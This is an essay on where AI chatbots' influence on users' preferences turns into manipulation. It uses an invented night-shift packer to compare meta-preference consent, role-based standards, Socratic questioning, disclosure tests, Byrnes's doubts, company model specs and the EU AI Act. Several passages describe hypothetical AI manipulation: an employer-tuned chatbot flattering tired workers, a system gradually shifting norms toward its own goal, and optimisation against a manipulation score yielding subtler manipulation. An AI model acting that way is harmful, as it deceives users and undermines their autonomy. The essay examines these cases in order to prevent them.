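A chatbot would influence the people who use it even if it never flattered anyone. Suppose Marta has packed parcels on night shifts for six years. Her back hurts, and she sleeps about five hours a day. In her first year she applied for several daytime jobs but got none, and she gradually stopped wanting one. She now says nights suit her better, and she asks a chatbot to write to her manager offering to work a sixth night each week.

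Along with the message, the chatbot could praise her stamina, which may make her prouder of a routine that is wearing her out. It could mention that the depot is advertising day shifts, which may make her want one again. Or it could add nothing. A rule against any influence on her preferences would favour adding nothing, but only if silence about the day shifts counts as neutral. Designers therefore need some way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation.

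### Asking how she wants to change

One proposal is to go by Marta's own views about what she should want and how she should come to want it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what preferences to have, from preference-change preferences, which are about how preferences form. Marta might be glad that she likes working nights but object that her employer talked her into it. Franklin and colleagues think influence should respect both kinds of preference, because her approval of the result doesn't justify a method she objects to.

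Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, explain why it isn't enough to measure how far a system has moved someone. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. A recommender that brought him round to mushrooms would change his preferences in a direction he wants. Someone else may enjoy a certain film and wish he didn't, so a recommender that deepened his taste for such films would be working against him. Knowing what caused a change doesn't show whether the person welcomes it, so the system has to find out. With Marta, that might go as follows:

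1. The chatbot writes the message she asked for.
2. It asks whether she is glad that nights have come to suit her, or wishes she still wanted day work.
3. If she wishes she still wanted day work, it mentions the vacancies. If she is glad, it asks whether she would like to hear about other jobs anyway.
4. If she says no, it drops the subject.

Ashton and Franklin compare this kind of consent to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. They also suggest showing users what a recommender has inferred about them, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals can say whether she really likes them. The chatbot could tell Marta that it assumes she wants as many shifts as possible, and she might correct it.

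To seek her consent properly before sharing the news about day shifts, the chatbot would have to predict how it would affect her, and nobody can do that reliably for one person. Asking may also partly persuade her, because she would learn from the question that there is something that could put her off her job.

The main weakness is that Marta's meta-preferences may come from the same place as her preferences. She may be proud of not wanting an easy life, much as Friedman's obedient wife wanted to have no disobedient wants. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant can make someone want chips without changing their wish to be healthy. But they admit that a recommender could first change users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their approval, and they don't know how easy that would be. An employer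 could do the same without software by praising its night workers' toughness for a year.

### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024) propose relying less on what each user wants. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They accept that a system can sometimes aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. But if her informed preferences change, for example because she has adapted to oppressive surroundings, they see no sense in which the new ones are more rational than the old.

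They think companies already train chatbots to meet standards, although engineers describe this as learning people's preferences. The people paid to compare replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy receiving it. That description fits raters who follow written instructions better than it fits users who give a thumbs-up, since a user may only mean that she liked the reply.

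Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch how a good general-purpose assistant would behave. It wouldn't assume from one request that Marta wants to work as much as possible. If she had to choose between secure nights and uncertain days, it would treat the choice as hard and help her compare the two without pretending to know which is better. It would look for the values behind her request. If she wants the sixth night to pay for her daughter's college course, a better-paid day job might suit her. It would also consider other people, such as a colleague who is counting on that shift.

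A system with a different role should behave differently. The depot's rostering program might be right to record her offer without asking about her daughter, though the agreed standards could require it to warn her when she is close to the legal limit on hours. Limiting each system to its role makes the standards easier to write, and people can argue about them without understanding how the system works.

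The negotiations need not follow the majority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. For night work, that might mean people who do it now and people who have given it up, two groups that could disagree. The depot's managers would also want a say, and they have more bargaining power than the packers.

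This proposal is more about who should set the rules than what the rules should be. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant lets people's values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate them. Marta's chatbot needs a standard for which kinds are acceptable, but they concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The people who negotiate the rules may also have adapted to their circumstances. If everyone in town thinks that only weak people complain about work, they may agree that an assistant should never raise the subject.

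### Questions instead of nudges

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Koralus (2025) argues that assistants should help people think instead of steering them towards a good result. He argues against Thaler and Sunstein's idea of nudging people, for example by enrolling staff in a pension unless they opt out. Marta's chatbot would nudge her if it listed the day vacancies first because it had worked out that days would be better for her.

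Sunstein has defended nudges partly by arguing that they are unavoidable, since every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus replies that many ways of presenting a choice make no difference to what people choose. He also thinks it is misleading to call every unplanned influence a kind of design, since many old cities grew up without a planner. He cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after accounting for unpublished failures. This somewhat weakens his case for alarm about AI, because if ordinary nudges barely work, AI nudges may not be much of a threat. However, a personal conversation could well be more persuasive than a box on a form.

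He gives several reasons to worry about nudging on a large scale:

- **People may stop learning.** Until the 1990s, many employees in Europe and the United States could count on a pension linked to their final salary, so it made sense to take what the employer gave them. Then the rules changed, and people who had never planned their finances had to start. Automatic enrolment may help them now and still leave them unprepared for the next change.
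- **Nobody can see the whole policy.** When a government puts warnings on sugary drinks, everyone sees the same label and can argue about it. If an AI system nudges each person differently, people have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus thinks a general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner.
- **The nudges could reach every part of life.** People partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant that was involved in most of Marta's decisions could shape the standards by which she judges it.
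- **Other people would exploit the system.** If one set of criteria decides what millions of users see, companies will work hard to satisfy those criteria, as they already do with search engines.

Koralus suggests modeling AI systems on a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's opinions influence which questions come up, but the tutor aims to help the student reach a view she can defend. The student may end up disagreeing with the tutor without either of them having failed. Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A person has reached it when her judgment would stay the same whichever appropriate questions she considered.

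He illustrates this with someone ordering dinner through an app in a hurry, who usually picks fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. They would make much the same choice after more thought. Then the app shows them what is most popular in their area, and they order that for fear of missing out. The options are the same, but they would not make this choice on reflection.

The chatbot might ask Marta whether she would still choose nights if the depot offered her days at the same pay. She may never have asked herself this question, which is close to Enoch's test for an adaptive preference. If she says she would take the days, the chatbot could ask whether she has looked for a day shift lately. If she says she would stay on nights, it could ask what she likes about them. She might mention the quiet, the other packers or being home when her daughter leaves for college. Khader's nurse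 learns in much the same way why her patient eats last.

Koralus doesn't think people have to answer every possible question. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to wonder whether a nicer group is eating somewhere else. Marta only asked for a message, so one or two questions are probably enough unless she wants more.

Questions can manipulate too, as Koralus concedes. If the chatbot asked whether Marta wants her daughter to remember her as always asleep, it would be using guilt to push her towards day work. He therefore requires that the system really aim to help the user reach a stable judgment, and that it seek the truth itself. An observer can't easily check either requirement from the conversation. Someone also has to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus wants users to draw on communities of truth-seekers that they choose to join, but if Marta joined an online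 group for proud night workers, its questions might never cover how night work affects her.

His case against nudging also applies mainly to nudges that someone else controls. He asks who would pay for an assistant that showed them warnings they hated. Few people would, but plenty of smokers might pay for one that nagged them, and it would be odd to say that it threatened their autonomy. The smokers' meta-preferences explain why such an assistant is acceptable, which the emphasis on questions does not.

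### Influence that survives an explanation

Another standard is whether the influence would still work if the user understood it. This extends Colburn's account of covert influence from explaining preferences to designing assistants. Before using a method, designers can write an honest explanation of what it is and why the system uses it, then ask whether the method would stop working if the user read the explanation.

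Suppose the chatbot tells Marta about the day shifts and adds that it did so because she mentioned her back and her sleep. The explanation doesn't make the information less useful, and it may help her decide how much weight to give it. Now suppose the depot pays for the chatbot and has tuned it to call packers "the toughest people in the building" whenever they seem tired. If Marta learned that, the compliment would probably stop influencing her.

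The standard is attractive because designers can apply it without deciding whether days or nights would be better for her. Researchers could also partly test it by explaining the method to a random half of users and seeing whether it still affected them as much as the others.

However, people can recognize an influence and still give in to it. Some philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden, but Ashton and Franklin side with those who think it doesn't. Marta may know that the chatbot's sympathy comes from training and still find it hard to end the conversation when nobody else asks about her night. The standard can also be too strict. A friend's joke may cheer her up enough to fill in an application, but it would cheer her up much less if he said that was why he told it.

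A chatbot can give a plausible reason for praising Marta, but that reason may not be what led to the praise. The chatbot may have praised her because similar replies earned high ratings in training, and only someone with access to the training records could find out. Disclosure to the user therefore works best alongside disclosure to outside researchers, who can also compare what different users see. Such comparisons would address some of Koralus's worry about personalised nudges.

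### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that there is a principled distinction between manipulation and other kinds of influence. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people's goals are too unsettled and too easy to change for anyone to define exactly when influencing them is manipulative. He needs a definition precise enough that a system far more capable than people could not find a way around it.

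Byrnes explains that the distinction between influence and manipulation seems obvious because of how people think about free will. Suppose Bob lies about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People say Bob is really responsible because they trace the action back to Bob's free will and stop there. Byrnes thinks this treats a person's will as uncaused, which nothing in the world is. The better a system can predict Ahmed, the less sense it makes to ask whether an action truly began with him. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

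He then considers possible replacements and rejects them:

- **Compare what the person wants with what she would want if the AI did nothing.** Telling Marta a plain fact about day shifts could change what she wants, so this would count against good advice too.
- **Compare it with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection.** Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result, and he has no idea how to train a system to care about it.
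- **Make the AI indifferent to what she ends up wanting.** This fits the ordinary idea of manipulation quite well. But Byrnes thinks a system can't explain something new and difficult unless it cares whether the listener understands, and what she comes to believe will affect what she wants.
- **Let people judge which conversations are good.** People's judgments can shift gradually, and a system with a strong goal of its own might shift them towards whatever serves that goal.

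Byrnes worries most about an AI system that aims to follow social norms but also has another goal, such as maximizing pleasure in the world. It could slowly change the norms until they allowed it to pursue that goal, and describe each step as helpful advice. He points out that people who are good at influencing others usually think of it as inspiration or leadership.

A commenter on the post offers a reason to think the distinction is real. A very intelligent system would probably divide problems among its parts, which would have to avoid rewriting one another's goals or the whole would stop working. A natural form of non-manipulation might therefore arise inside any such system. Byrnes replies that human minds don't consist of separate parts in that way. For example, a person drying a sweater for the evening keeps the evening in mind the whole time. Even if the commenter is right, the system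 might not extend the same restraint to people.

Byrnes may be right about where the intuition comes from, but that doesn't mean nothing can replace it. Neither Colburn nor Christman requires a choice to be uncaused. Someone who could predict Ahmed perfectly could still tell whether he acted because he was wrong about the button, as with Bob's lie, or because he was right about it, as with a true warning.

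True statements can also steer people, which is the harder problem. Suppose a system could predict how Marta would respond to any accurate sentence about her work. Five facts about spinal injuries would lead her to resign, and five about local unemployment would lead her to volunteer for the sixth night. Whoever chose the facts would determine what she wanted, even though everything the system told her was true and relevant. Requiring a balanced selection would help, but several selections might be balanced and still affect her differently.

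The proposed standards are useful even without a sharp line. A doctor can tell Marta that she sleeps too little, even though there is no exact number of lost hours at which night work becomes harmful. Lying to her about the vacancies fails nearly any version of these standards, and so does secretly flattering her on her employer's behalf. The standards also have different weaknesses, so using them together catches more manipulation. The paid compliment might pass the meta-preferences test if Marta liked being tough, but it would fail the disclosure test. The chatbot's sympathy might pass the disclosure test but fail the meta-preferences test, because Marta might say that she doesn't want to need it.

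How much these standards help depends on who applies them. A reviewer who reads a conversation can use judgment in a borderline case. If engineers turn the same standards into a score and train a system to maximise it, the system may learn to score well without meeting the standards. In the experiments by Williams, Carroll and their colleagues, filtering out bad replies sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Byrnes writes about future AI that works somewhat like a brain, and says he has no comment on language models. His objection is strongest for a system that predicts people much better than its reviewers do.

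### What the developers' rules require

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's "genuine interest". Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude that way. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude can be acceptable unless she has said that she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about her having other support.

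The rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude combine several standards. Endorsement on reflection appeals to the user's idealised preferences, and "genuine interest" may go beyond what she wants. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It asks Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that manipulation is corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. The constitution also includes a form of the disclosure test, treating it as a bad sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

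The constitution supports writing Marta's message because it tells Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives. It also tells Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing, which would justify a remark about her back and the day shifts. It doesn't settle what Claude should do if, on reflection, she would endorse working six nights a week because she judges herself by standards she picked up at the depot. Anthropic leaves this to Claude's judgment and acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

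OpenAI's rules have changed more visibly. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version, which included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, that might stop a chatbot from telling Marta that she is wrong to think nobody is hiring. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained that the company wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions without "steering users with an agenda". This allows unwelcome facts but rules out the depot's compliments.

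The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool to their needs, as far as is safe and feasible. It also discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and what kinds of relationship with teenagers are appropriate. Marta's belief that no day jobs exist is one such premise.

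Autonomy in these rules is mostly what Enoch calls sovereignty, meaning that the user has the final say. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives human autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own initiative. That protects Marta from a chatbot that would override her instructions for her own good, but it does less to address the possibility that her wants are not fully her own. If she customises the chatbot to cheer her on through every extra shift, she is exercising the kind of autonomy OpenAI wants to maximise, and the limit on emotional reliance may not apply to her.

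Both companies wrote these rules themselves and expect to keep revising them. They also earn money when people use their products, so it matters whether outsiders can check that the chatbots follow the rules.

### What the EU prohibits

European law sets a limit that companies can't revise. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. Franklin and colleagues discuss the draft of 2021, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The final version also covers techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. For the ban to apply, all of the following must be true:

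1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the ban without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, since the effect is enough. The ban can also cover harm that builds up over time, according to the Act's preamble. But a gradual change in what someone wants will often fail at least one of the ban's conditions. The table applies these conditions to four invented cases.

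| What happens | Prohibited technique? | Impaired decision? | Significant harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The depot's chatbot falsely tells Marta that the day jobs have gone, so she stays on nights and injures her back | Yes, deception | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot agrees with her every week that nights suit her | Doubtful | Hard to show, since she might have stayed anyway | Possibly |
| A friendly chatbot leaves her wanting more conversations while enjoying them less | Doubtful | Not clearly tied to any decision | Not obviously |
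| A feed slightly changes which political issues she puts first | Doubtful | Hard to show | Unlikely for her alone |

Only the first is clearly illegal under this part of the Act. In the second, the chatbot may have kept her from changing her mind, but a lawyer would need to show that she would otherwise have left. The friendly chatbot resembles the warmer versions that Kirk and colleagues tested, which did no measurable harm. Crisp's single-frame adverts are subliminal, but the ban would probably not cover them if an AI system chose them, because buying an unwanted ice cream is not a significant harm.

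Article 5 separately bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired. It might apply if the depot's software offered Marta a sixth night whenever it predicted that she couldn't pay her rent.

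Article 5 mostly protects people's decisions, and a person's preferences can change without impairing their ability to decide. Suppose an app shows Marta cheerful, accurate videos about night work every day for a year because she watches them to the end, and she comes to love working nights. When the depot then offers her a day job, she makes an informed decision to turn it down, knowing the pay, the hours and the risk to her back. A regulator would need to know how she ranked day and night work a year earlier to find out whether the app had changed what she wanted, but Article 5 doesn't require anyone to have asked her.
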